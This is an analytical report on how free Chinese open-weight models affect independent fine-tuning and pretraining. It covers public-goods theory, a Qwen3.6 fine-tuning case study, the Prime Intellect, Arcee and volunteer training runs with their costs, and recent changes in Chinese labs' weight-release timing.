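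Crowding out is complete only under particular conditions. Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the theorem that moving income between contributors leaves total provision unchanged, as long as the same people keep contributing. The theorem fails when the transfer involves people who gave nothing or makes someone stop giving. By the same logic, a government that taxes contributors to pay for the good can displace their gifts dollar for dollar. Hobbyists do not pay for Qwen, so the theory gives no reason to expect total displacement. Faias and colleagues also cite a result that, when there are many potential contributors, only the richest one gives. The supply of base models is not that concentrated, since developers also build on models from Google and Meta, but Alibaba's Qwen is the largest single source.

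The economist Andreoni argued that this result could not accurately describe real charities such as the American Red Cross. He added a private reward from giving itself, a "warm glow", and found that crowding out was then only partial. Model builders get similar private rewards, learning and enjoyment, from doing the work themselves, and Alibaba cannot supply these by releasing a better model.

The standard theory assumes that contributions add up, as donations to a radio station do. But a weaker general-purpose model adds almost nothing for someone who already has a stronger one. Economists call goods like this "best-shot" goods because only the best contribution counts. A strong free release should therefore displace independent general-purpose models more than the standard theory implies. Datasets, tests, software tools and adapters for separate purposes do add up. If incentives work this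 way, free weights should shift independent effort from general models to these other contributions.

Developers may also hold off on building something useful because they hope someone else will do it. Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, treats open-source programs as privately provided public goods and offers this as a possible explanation for why some useful programs never get written. The hope is unusually reasonable with fine-tunes, because a lab with far more money may solve the problem in its next release. Status can have the opposite effect. Sacks (2021), in *Incentives for the Over-Provision of Public Goods*, shows that status rewards reduce free-riding but can lead people to produce so much that contributions crowd each other. Hugging Face's huge stock of barely downloaded models looks more like overproduction, although some of those uploads are probably just practice or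 storage.

### Does a better base leave less to improve?

Recent papers on AI openness put the choices of labs and adapters into the same calculation. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse a game between a "generalist", who makes a base model, and a "specialist", who fine-tunes it. The specialist's best choice is:

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

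Here α₀ is the base model's performance and α₁ its performance after fine-tuning. Openness, ω, runs from 0 for a model that the lab keeps to itself to 1 for a fully open one. The generalist's share of the revenue is δ, and c is the cost of running the model relative to the revenue it brings in. For a fully open model, ω equals 1 and the formula shrinks to:

α₁ = α₀ + (1 − c) / 2

The improvement, (1 − c) / 2, does not depend on α₀, so a specialist in this game improves a strong base by as much as a weak one. This result follows from the assumption that an improvement of a given size costs the same wherever it starts. The assumption fails when a task has a maximum score and the base model is already close to it. A fine-tune that adds 15 points to a model at 60 per cent cannot add 15 to one at 90.

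In the game, the specialist also earns revenue on all of α₁, including the part that came from the base. When anyone can download that base, competitors can offer it unmodified, and customers will pay the specialist only for its improvements. Qiu and colleagues include reputation as a reward for openness, but assign it to the lab.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a lab's choice of openness over two periods in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In the first, a company adapts the lab's model and learns how to work with it, which makes that model family easier to adapt again. In the second, a rival model appears. Openness helps the lab attract the company initially, but it also produces public tools and configurations that make the rival easier to adopt. Xu and colleagues find that, under some conditions, the lab's best level of openness first falls and then rises as this model-specific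 learning gets stronger.

Much of Xu and colleagues' analysis concerns licence fees, so it applies better to the labs' paid services than to the freely licensed weights of Qwen and DeepSeek. Their point about learning does apply to independent developers. If most of what a developer learned from tuning Qwen3.6 carries over to a later Qwen but not to Google's Gemma, staying with Qwen takes less work. If it carries over to any model, as a good set of training examples should, the developer can switch whenever something better arrives, and Xu and colleagues find that the lab then has more trouble keeping customers. Developers who move from model to model are acting as though most of what they have learned carries over.

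### How long attention lasts

The length of a lead, T, affects the result of the $200 example most and is the hardest part to observe. Choksi and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They collected the comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a model's files) for 1.12 million Hugging Face models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any. Among those, activity lasted 43.49 days and involved 1.96 people on average.

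For models that stayed active for at least 100 days, comments peaked soon after discussion began and fell steeply within about 50 days. The largest communities declined most reliably, the opposite of the usual pattern in open-source software. People moved to other models instead of leaving altogether. Developers who used Apple's MLX software, for example, gathered around each new release, then moved to the next. Choksi and colleagues compare this to a software project whose community left for a competing version every 50 days.

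Their explanation is that new models quickly replace old ones. Their data can't confirm this, because comments are poor evidence of use. Many came from people who were having trouble running a model, so a lack of comments may mean that the problems were solved. A company could process invoices with the same fine-tune for three years without posting anything. The sample also ends before DeepSeek's R1, so it misses the period when Chinese releases dominated. Hugging Face repeats the six-week figure in its spring 2026 report as evidence that developers must update their models often to stay relevant. The figure is reasonable evidence that models lose publicity without updates, but weak evidence that they become less useful. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) also conjectures that downloads of each DeepSeek model slow as better models appear.

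Attention is the right measure of the reward from reputation. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 derivatives of 805 popular base models from 2024, all published within a year of their base. They measured recognition by "likes", the site's equivalent of bookmarks, and estimated how likes varied with the number of days since the base came out and the number of rival derivatives published that week, controlling for downloads of the derivative and its base.

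Derivatives released late or in crowded weeks got fewer likes, but the effects were small. Liu and colleagues estimate that publishing six weeks later is associated with roughly 4 or 5 per cent fewer likes, as is having twice as many rivals in the same week. A six-month delay is associated with about 18 per cent fewer. They counted all likes in February 2026, so later derivatives had less time to collect them, which may explain part of the difference. But controlling for downloads probably hides part of the effect of being late, because a late release is likely to lose downloads too. The direction is believable, but these estimates do not justify rushing out a worse fine-tune to beat someone else by a week.

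### An attempt to improve Qwen3.6

*QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (June 2026), a developer's write-up, shows how hard it can be to improve a strong base model. Qwen3.6-27B is good at coding and just small enough to run on a powerful home computer. The developer wanted to make it better at working through a harness, a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. Harnesses matter a great deal, and the write-up quotes scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same benchmark that range from 33.9 to 49.6 per cent depending on the harness.

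The developer distilled stronger models into Qwen by collecting records of their work on coding tasks, keeping mainly the successful ones, and training Qwen on them with QLoRA. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 realistic command-line tasks. The developer first tried OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, gave up on it after repeated technical failures, and switched to OpenHands and Pi.

| Harness | Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Training records | Tasks passed | Score |
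|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Original | None | 22 of 89 | 24.72% |
| OpenHands | First fine-tune | About 1,000, without reasoning | 31 of 89 | 34.83% |
| OpenHands | Second fine-tune | The same, plus about 500 with reasoning | 21 of 89 | 23.60% |
| Pi | Original | None | 38 of 89 | 42.70% |
| Pi | First fine-tune | About 1,600, mostly without reasoning | 25 of 89 | 28.09% |
| Pi | Second fine-tune | About 1,200, with full reasoning | 36 of 89 | 40.45% |

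The first Pi fine-tune learned mainly from closed models that do not reveal their reasoning, meaning the working they write out before they act. It made faulty tool calls, got stuck in loops and lost 13 tasks. The second learned from open-weight models with their reasoning included and recovered nearly all of the loss. It broke problems into smaller steps and checked its work more carefully, but also explored too much and ran out of time.

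Only one of the four fine-tunes beat the original model, and it solved nine more tasks. Moving the original model from the OpenHands harness to Pi gained sixteen, so a developer with an evening to spend would have gained more by changing harnesses than by fine-tuning.

These are weak measurements, though. The developer ran each version once, and on 89 tasks chance can shift a score of around 40 per cent by about five points. The two-task gap between the original and the second fine-tune on Pi could easily be chance, and even the nine-task gain on OpenHands could be partly luck. The second Pi fine-tune had one hour per task and the original had three, which may have lowered the fine-tune's score. On OpenHands, the original ran at 8-bit precision and the fine-tunes at 4-bit. The training data are private, so nobody else can repeat the work.

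This was also close to the hardest test a fine-tuner could choose, because Alibaba itself spends heavily on coding and had probably left little to add. In the formula, q − f was about zero, leaving only the private reward. The developer described the post as a first attempt at writing up results and an account of lessons learned, and one reader called the Pi fine-tune useful and asked for a version to run on a Mac. These are real returns that would remain after Alibaba's next release.

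### Whether fine-tuning still pays

The case against fine-tuning has grown stronger as base models have improved. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* argues that the easiest uses, such as teaching a model a format or a tone, have largely disappeared because new models follow instructions. Arize has a commercial interest here, since it sells tools for evaluating AI systems and recommends more evaluation instead, but recent models can usually produce a format such as a table when asked.

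Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's general abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026) gives the example of a model that sorts insurance claims. The model has to notice when two accounts of an accident disagree about the order of events, but nobody would think to include that in the training examples. A full fine-tune, which changes all the weights, can teach the model to sort claims while weakening the general ability that sorting depends on. Methods that restrict how much the weights can change reduce this risk, but the first Pi fine-tune shows that QLoRA does not remove it.

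The third objection is maintenance. Pan (2026), in *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain*, compares a fine-tune to a private copy of someone else's software, which is easy to create but hard to keep up to date. His main example is OpenAI, which announced in May 2026 that it was winding down its self-service fine-tuning. New customers lost access immediately, existing customers can start no new training jobs after January 2027, and their tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

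Much of this objection does not apply to open weights. The article *when to fine tune and when not to*, on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, notes that developers who can download the tuned weights need not worry about a provider withdrawing the model. A new Qwen release puts pressure on the owner of an older fine-tuned model to update, but there is no deadline, so the owner can compare the two and switch only if the new one does the job better. The article still describes fine-tuning as a minority solution, and estimates that in about a quarter of cases there is no known better way to reach the goal.

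Those cases are mostly narrow. Hugging Face reports that models with only hundreds of millions of parameters are useful for search, tagging and document processing, and that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million. A model that size follows instructions less well than Qwen3.6-27B, so training it on one task can improve it much more.

Cost often matters more than accuracy in such work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company processes a million documents a month. A large free model does this for $500 a month, and a small fine-tuned one does it equally well for $50. The savings recover the $200 spent on the fine-tune in about two weeks. A better large model would not remove that saving. Only a small model that could do the task without training would, and small free models are improving too.

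Forrester's *the market is finally making fine tuned models happen* makes this argument for businesses, adding that tuned models can run on devices near their users and learn from a company's own data. In October 2025, Voss's *2026 is the year of fine-tuned small models* predicted that companies would return to small models because they wanted better profit margins and frontier models were improving more slowly. The second reason holds up less well than the first, since Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.6-27B beats a much larger earlier flagship at coding is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

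Most of the privacy benefit attributed to fine-tuning comes from running the model locally, since an unmodified Qwen on a home computer is as private as a tuned one. Privacy is a reason to fine-tune only when the private data teach the model something, such as a hospital's abbreviations or the way one office has coded its invoices for twenty years. That advantage can last much longer than six weeks, because Alibaba doesn't have those data, even if it releases a better general model every quarter.

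## Have free Chinese models put people off training their own?

Prime Intellect and Arcee AI, two startups with unusually full public records, moved in opposite directions on whether to pretrain their own models. Prime Intellect pretrained its first model in 2024, then built the next two on Chinese releases. Arcee started out adapting other labs' models, then spent most of its remaining cash on pretraining its own, partly because the best free ones came from China. Volunteers still pretrain models together over the internet, although these models are much weaker than Qwen or DeepSeek. Only Prime Intellect's record looks as if free Chinese models put a developer off pretraining, and in its reports the company gives a different reason for the change.

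### INTELLECT-1 and pretraining on borrowed computers

Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and tools for training models, pretrained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days, from October to November 2024 (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Thirty companies and individuals lent it servers in five countries, with up to 112 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips running at once.

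Chips that train a model together normally exchange their changes to the weights after every step, over data-centre links up to a thousand times faster than the connections between the servers Prime Intellect used. Prime Intellect had each eight-chip server train alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before the servers averaged their changes. It also shrank each number they sent from 32 bits to 8. The servers therefore sent 400 times less data than usual (100 × 4). They spent 83 per cent of their time training when spread across three continents, and 96 per cent when all were in the United States.

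INTELLECT-1 was weak even for 2024. It scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 2023 scored 46.9 per cent after training on the same amount of text. Post-training raised INTELLECT-1's score to 49.9 per cent, using tools from Arcee and partly training the model to imitate the outputs of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1.

Better models were therefore already free when Prime Intellect began. It went ahead to show that scattered computers could train a model. Jaghouar and colleagues worry that only a few companies and governments can afford to train advanced AI, which gives them too much control over it. They argue that pooled computers could rival the biggest data centres if contributors had a reason to join, and point out that Bitcoin's network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. The wish to show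 that this kind of training works is one of the private rewards in the decision formula, so a stronger free model does not weaken it.

### Why Prime Intellect switched to Chinese bases

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) followed in May 2025. The team started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family that they considered the best of its size, and trained it for two weeks with reinforcement learning. A program checked the model's many attempts at each of the 285,000 mathematics and programming problems in the training set.

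Prime Intellect's own cluster updated the weights, while outside contributors ran the model on their machines to produce the attempts. The team thinks this split makes reinforcement learning better suited than pretraining to scattered computers. Producing the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the weights, and contributors could do it at their own speed without exchanging data with one another. Producing attempts also needs less memory than training, so consumer graphics cards can be enough.

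However, reinforcement learning only works on a model that already solves some of the problems. INTELLECT-1 would have been a poor starting point, since it solved only 38.6 per cent of grade-school word problems even after post-training. Without a free model as good as QwQ, the project would have needed a much larger pretraining run first. In this case a Chinese release made possible a project that people with modest hardware could join.

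*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, late 2025) describes a model built from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are used for each token. The team trained it over two months on a central cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips, with no volunteers' machines. They also used other Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 wrote most of the example answers for fine-tuning, and small Qwen models helped sort the practice problems by difficulty.

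The table compares both models with the ones the Chinese labs had released. All scores are percentages.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 | 84.6 | 90.8 | +6.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 | 82.0 | 88.0 | +6.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 | 61.5 | 69.3 | +7.8 |
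| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 | 73.3 | 74.4 | +1.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 | – | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | – | – | – | 73.9 | 81.9 | +8.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | – | – | – | 13.3 | 14.6 | +1.3 |

The two teams used different versions of LiveCodeBench, so each model is comparable only with the one beside it.

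INTELLECT-2 barely improved on QwQ. Its largest gain on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, was less than one problem, and it got worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that Alibaba had already trained QwQ extensively with reinforcement learning, which left little to add, and that they probably needed a better base, such as the newly released Qwen3. They also found that QwQ became unstable in training sooner than another model built on the same Qwen pretraining. They suspect that each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one harder.

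INTELLECT-3 did better, beating GLM-4.5-Air on all six tests. But the table uses the version of GLM-4.5-Air that Z.ai had post-trained, so the scores show that Prime Intellect's post-training was better than Z.ai's. They don't show how much Prime Intellect improved the base model. Z.ai's next model, GLM-4.6, has more than three times as many parameters and beat INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests.

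The gap between the two projects is weak evidence for the team's suspicion about repeated reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 began from a base model that nobody had post-trained, but it also had far more computing power. Still, the gap gives independent developers a reason to care whether a lab publishes its base model as well as the finished one.

Prime Intellect also has a commercial reason to build on free models. In its *INTELLECT-3* announcement, the company describes the model as an example of what customers could do with the software on its platform, and hopes that "every company can be an AI company". Strong free models make that software more valuable because they give customers more worth customising. The company also published its training software and the practice tasks it had used, each with automatic scoring. By then its public collection held more than 500 such tasks. Like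 good training examples, these tasks stay useful when a better base model arrives.

### Why Arcee stopped relying on other labs

Arcee started by post-training open models for companies. Its technical chief, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that 64 H100s had been enough for that work. To find out whether it could pretrain a model itself, Arcee built one with 4.5 billion parameters, which it released in July 2025. It then decided to build one almost ninety times as large.

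The company explained its decision in Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, which opens by observing that Chinese labs now define much of the state of the art in open models, while most American work consists of polishing other people's. It gives these reasons for pretraining:

- On some difficult tasks, more post-training had stopped helping, and the remaining errors came from gaps in the base model.
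- Business customers were asking where the base model came from, what data went into it and which licences covered it. Arcee could not answer for a model that another lab had pretrained.
- Arcee expects future products to keep learning from their users, and thinks that a company needs to control its whole training process to build them.

Only the customers' questions have much to do with China. Arcee argues that an American data supply gives customers legal certainty that foreign models cannot, though an American model with undisclosed data would raise some of the same questions. The argument about learning products is the least convincing, because anyone who has the weights can keep training them, as Prime Intellect did with GLM. The complaint about gaps in the base model is more serious, because a developer can wait for a better base but cannot choose what the lab will improve.

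Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe the worry about dependence in similar terms in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, writing that businesses benefit from models they can own and run without "reliance on opaque third-party checkpoints" (saved sets of model weights). Being unable to vouch for what was inside a free model was a bigger problem for Arcee than the chance that the model might disappear.

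Arcee practiced by training two smaller mixture-of-experts models, Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters, and Trinity Mini, with 26 billion. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The data company DatologyAI helped assemble the training text, and Prime Intellect provided computing power and engineering. Pretraining used 17 trillion tokens and took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Arcee told Interconnects that it had spent $20 million on four models in six months, including salaries, data, storage and operations.

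The first two people credited on the Trinity report work at Prime Intellect, which was helping with the Trinity run at about the time it published INTELLECT-3. Prime Intellect was therefore still doing pretraining for a customer while building its own model on a free base. It had worked with that customer since INTELLECT-1, so the two companies are not independent cases.

Chinese releases also helped Arcee to pretrain. Trinity's mixture-of-experts layers follow a DeepSeek design, its tokenizer started from DeepSeek-V3's, and part of its attention mechanism, which weighs earlier text, comes from a Qwen paper. Arcee trained it with Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. Muon became popular through the NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small model quickly, but Atkins said it seemed a safe enough bet because Moonshot AI had just used it for Kimi. A startup that can afford only one large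 run saves a lot of money when other labs have already published what works.

Just before the release, Atkins gave preliminary scores in the mid-eighties on AIME 2025, 75 on GPQA Diamond and 82 on MMLU-Pro. INTELLECT-3 had scored 88.0, 74.4 and 81.9. The test conditions probably differed, and Arcee still planned another month of reinforcement learning. Even so, the model Arcee had pretrained at great expense did about as well on these tests as INTELLECT-3, which had a quarter as many parameters and which Prime Intellect had built on a free base model. Arcee's main practical gains from pretraining its own model were a known origin and full control.

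It had also roughly reached its target. Atkins said the target in the summer of 2025 had been the base model of GLM-4.5, because a team that needs six months to train a model cannot know what it will be competing with at the end. GLM-4.5 scored 83.3, 77.0 and 83.5 on the same three tests. Z.ai had released two stronger versions by the time Trinity Large came out.

### How people received Trinity

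The clearest evidence of how people received Trinity concerns investors. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said almost every leading venture capital firm had turned the company down, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from early August. Six weeks later, Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026) reported that new investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion.

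According to the Wall Street Journal report, two other American startups, Reflection AI and Poolside, are betting on open-weight models. Poolside released a new version of its Laguna models in July 2026. Its co-chief executive, Jason Warner, said there was enormous demand for a leading open model from an American company. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Arcee's new valuation suggests that some investors came to agree with him.

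A high valuation does not show that developers use Trinity. Interconnects praised Trinity, but its editor, Nathan Lambert, co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, which calls for this kind of American model, and he describes Arcee's team as friends. Atkins said most of the enthusiasm for the two smaller models had gone to Trinity Mini. He expects small models to bring Arcee the best return in the long run because they can save customers a lot.

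### What the runs cost

Arcee's $20 million covers a whole company's work for half a year, so it is not comparable with the rental price of one training run. Chip-hours are a fairer measure. The INTELLECT-3 report gives its hardware and time but no price, and the arithmetic is simple:

512 chips × 24 hours × 60 days ≈ 737,000 chip-hours

The table does the same for the other models and adds a price at an invented rate of $3 per chip-hour.

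| Model | Work | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Price at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pretraining, 10 billion parameters | Up to 112 H100s, 42 days | Under 113,000 | Under $0.34 million |
| Covenant-72B | Pretraining, 72 billion | Volunteers' B200s | About 260,000 | $0.8 million |
| Trinity Mini | Pretraining, 26 billion | 512 H200s, about 45 days | About 553,000 | $1.7 million |
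| INTELLECT-3 | Post-training, 106 billion | 512 H200s, two months | Up to 737,000 | $2.2 million |
| Trinity Large | Pretraining, 400 billion | 2,048 B300s, 33 days | About 1,622,000 | $4.9 million |

These are rough figures. The totals for INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-3 assume that every chip ran the whole time, but INTELLECT-1's run began with only 32 chips. The B200 and B300 are newer and faster than the H100 and H200, so an hour on either does more work and usually costs more. The organisers of Covenant-72B, the volunteer model described below, did not publish its chip-hours, so its figure is an estimate based on the number of tokens each participant processed in a round. It leaves out work that the organisers rejected, which would add roughly 45 per cent.

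The most useful comparison is between Trinity Mini and INTELLECT-3, because both were trained on 512 H200s. Prime Intellect probably used more chip-hours to post-train INTELLECT-3 from a free model than Arcee used to pretrain Trinity Mini from scratch, although INTELLECT-3 is four times the size and Trinity Mini needed post-training as well. Still, building on free weights is cheap only for developers who make modest changes. Trying to beat the original lab's post-training can easily cost as much as a pretraining run.

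Even at $3 an hour, the pretraining run for Trinity Large would account for only about a quarter of the $20 million. The rest was spent on the three other models, staff, data and experiments. DatologyAI used up to 2,048 H100s to generate synthetic training text. An independent group that counts only chip rental will badly underestimate what a large model costs.

### Pretraining with strangers

Volunteer pretraining continued after Prime Intellect moved to a central cluster. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest run of this kind up to March 2026, which pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with at least 70 participants. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, whereas INTELLECT-1 had accepted only approved contributors.

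An open door creates a problem, because a participant could send in useless or copied work and still collect a reward. Covenant-72B dealt with this in rounds:

1. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, within a 20-minute window, on data that the system had assigned to it.
2. It sent back only its largest changes to the weights and carried the rest over to the next round.
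3. A validator, a program that checks submissions, applied some of them to the model and measured whether its errors fell. A submission that helped more on other data than on the participant's own data got a negative score, which catches people who copy.
4. The validator chose up to 20 submissions. Everyone downloaded and averaged them, then started the next round from the same updated model.

Bittensor, a blockchain network whose members contribute computing power to AI projects, kept the register of participants and provided the means to reward them.

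The second step is what made the run possible over ordinary internet connections. From each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent 64. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

That is about 146 times less data. Exchanging it took 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time training.

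Recruiting people was harder. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and the validator accepted 16.9 submissions. Fewer people took part than the organisers had planned for, so they had to extend the training schedule. The entry requirement probably made recruitment harder, since each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, the equivalent of a data-centre server. Participation was "permissionless" in the sense that nobody had to approve it, but most people could not afford the hardware.

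Lidin and colleagues compared the result with Meta's Llama 2 and LLM360's K2, two free models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. LLM360 is an open research project, and its K2 is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
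| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |

Covenant-72B was competitive with Llama 2 despite using less training text, which is good evidence that the method works. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the comparison includes no Chinese model. On MMLU-Pro, the post-trained Covenant-72B scored 40.9 per cent, while Senghaas and colleagues measured 73.9 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air. Part of the gap is because GLM-4.5-Air works through a problem before answering and Covenant-72B does not. Covenant-72B also costs more to run because it uses all 72 billion parameters for every token, while GLM-4.5-Air uses 12 billion. Someone who just wants a good model therefore has no reason to choose Covenant-72B.

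A run much more accessible to hobbyists came in July 2026. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, pretrained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B in 40 days alongside a few of the organisers' own machines. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed enough memory for the whole model, but Pluralis-8B was split into stages small enough for a home computer to handle one. The machines had to pass intermediate results to each other at every step, so the organisers compressed that traffic about a hundredfold. The software also had to keep each step going when a home computer dropped out without warning.

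Pluralis-8B was trained on 500 billion tokens, half as many as INTELLECT-1. None of these volunteer runs used much more than 1 trillion, while Trinity Large used 17 trillion and DeepSeek-V4 more than 32 trillion. Volunteers have trained larger models since 2024, but on hardly more text, and the free models they would have to match have moved a long way ahead.

### Were they discouraged?

The best evidence that free Chinese models have discouraged pretraining comes from Prime Intellect, which pretrained one model before DeepSeek's R1 came out and then used Chinese bases for its next two. According to Hugging Face's summer figures, most large American open models in early 2026 were also adapted from Chinese ones. Prime Intellect says that reinforcement learning had become the most productive stage of training and was easier to distribute among many machines. It never says that a stronger free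 model made pretraining pointless. Both explanations may be true, because the Chinese labs' free bases allow a small company to start at the reinforcement learning stage.

Arcee's case suggests the opposite. The quality of the Chinese models and customers' doubts about them together created a market for a model with a known origin, and published Chinese methods made it cheaper to build. Poolside and Reflection AI are pursuing the same market. But this works only for developers with customers who will pay for a known origin and investors who will wait, and most independent developers have neither.

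Other teams pretrain partly for reasons that a better Qwen model does not affect. Ai2 builds its Olmo models, described in *Olmo 3*, so that researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. The organisers of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B wanted to prove that open groups could pretrain at all.

All of these teams are also a biased sample, because groups that drop their plans don't publish technical reports. The teams most likely to drop their plans are those that wanted a good general-purpose model for its own sake and could afford a small run but not a competitive one. A community group with $300,000 could have paid for something like INTELLECT-1 in 2024. In 2026 the same money would pay for either a model far behind the free ones or a serious attempt to improve one of them, and improving one is the sensible choice for most such groups.

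There is a little direct evidence that some volunteers did not much mind whose weights they started from. The INTELLECT-2 report lists 18 contributors by name or online handle, and eight of them also appear in the acknowledgements for INTELLECT-1. At least some of the people who had lent computers to pretrain a model from scratch therefore did so again for one that started from Alibaba's weights. Two of the other names look like Prime Intellect staff, and the list doesn't give anyone's reasons for taking part.

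Hobbyists can still pretrain their own models if they accept a small one. HobbyLM, for example, had a budget of $800. They could never afford the multimillion-dollar pretraining runs that Prime Intellect and Arcee weighed against starting from a free base model.

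## How have the labs' release decisions changed?

Chinese labs released model weights far more often in 2025 than before, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai still published the weights of flagship models in 2026. But the terms have tightened since the summer. Moonshot and Alibaba now sell access to a new flagship for one or two weeks before they release its weights, and their licences restrict companies that want to resell it. Alibaba, whose models matter most to independent developers, has switched between releasing and withholding its flagships' weights, and its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is available only through an API.

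### The opening of 2025

Other Chinese labs began releasing more open-weight models soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By Hugging Face's count, Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, multiplied theirs. Moonshot had been known for a closed chatbot until it published the weights of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. MiniMax published M1 in June 2025 and M2 in October.

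Release counts are a poor guide to what a lab does with its best model. ByteDance published a 36-billion-parameter model, Seed-OSS, in August 2025 but kept Doubao, its main line, for its own services. Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 in March 2025 and, as promised, published the weights on 30 June, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and in sizes that hobbyists could run. Its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, came out that November and was available only through an API. This was a full year before Alibaba kept back Qwen4-Max, but it drew much less attention than Alibaba's decision, probably because few independent developers were building on ERNIE.

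### From launch to download

This table covers the main releases of the labs other than Alibaba.

| Lab | Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | March 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | None at launch |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Same day |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July, after 11 days |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 5 November, after 13 days |
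| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | Same day |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13–16 June 2026 | 17 June |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Summer 2026 | 25 August, after a deliberate delay |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Promised |

DeepSeek still releases its models with open weights, the practice that made it famous. It posted V4-Pro and V4-Flash on Hugging Face the day it announced them, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*, and released them under the MIT licence, according to the technology site The Decoder. DeepSeek called them previews, but anyone could download them.

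Moonshot also used to publish a model's weights at launch. When it released Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, on 12 June 2026, the weights were already online, according to Clauday's *Kimi K2.7-Code*. Five weeks later, it launched K3 only on its own platform, according to the newsletter Interconnected (not Interconnects). Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) confirms that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as promised.

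Moonshot AI repeated the pattern with K3.1 Pro in the autumn. Its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, already described the model as open-weight. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, covered the launch on 23 October and reported that Moonshot had reduced the hacking material in the training data before releasing the weights. The weights reached Hugging Face about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

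Z.ai now waits longer between launching a model and publishing its weights, and it gives safety as the reason. It launched GLM-5.2 on its own chatbot and API in mid-June and published the weights under the MIT licence within four days. It held back the benchmark scores until the weights were out, so outsiders could check them immediately. It delayed the GLM-5.3 weights over cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, on DeepLearning.AI's site. Z.ai released them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

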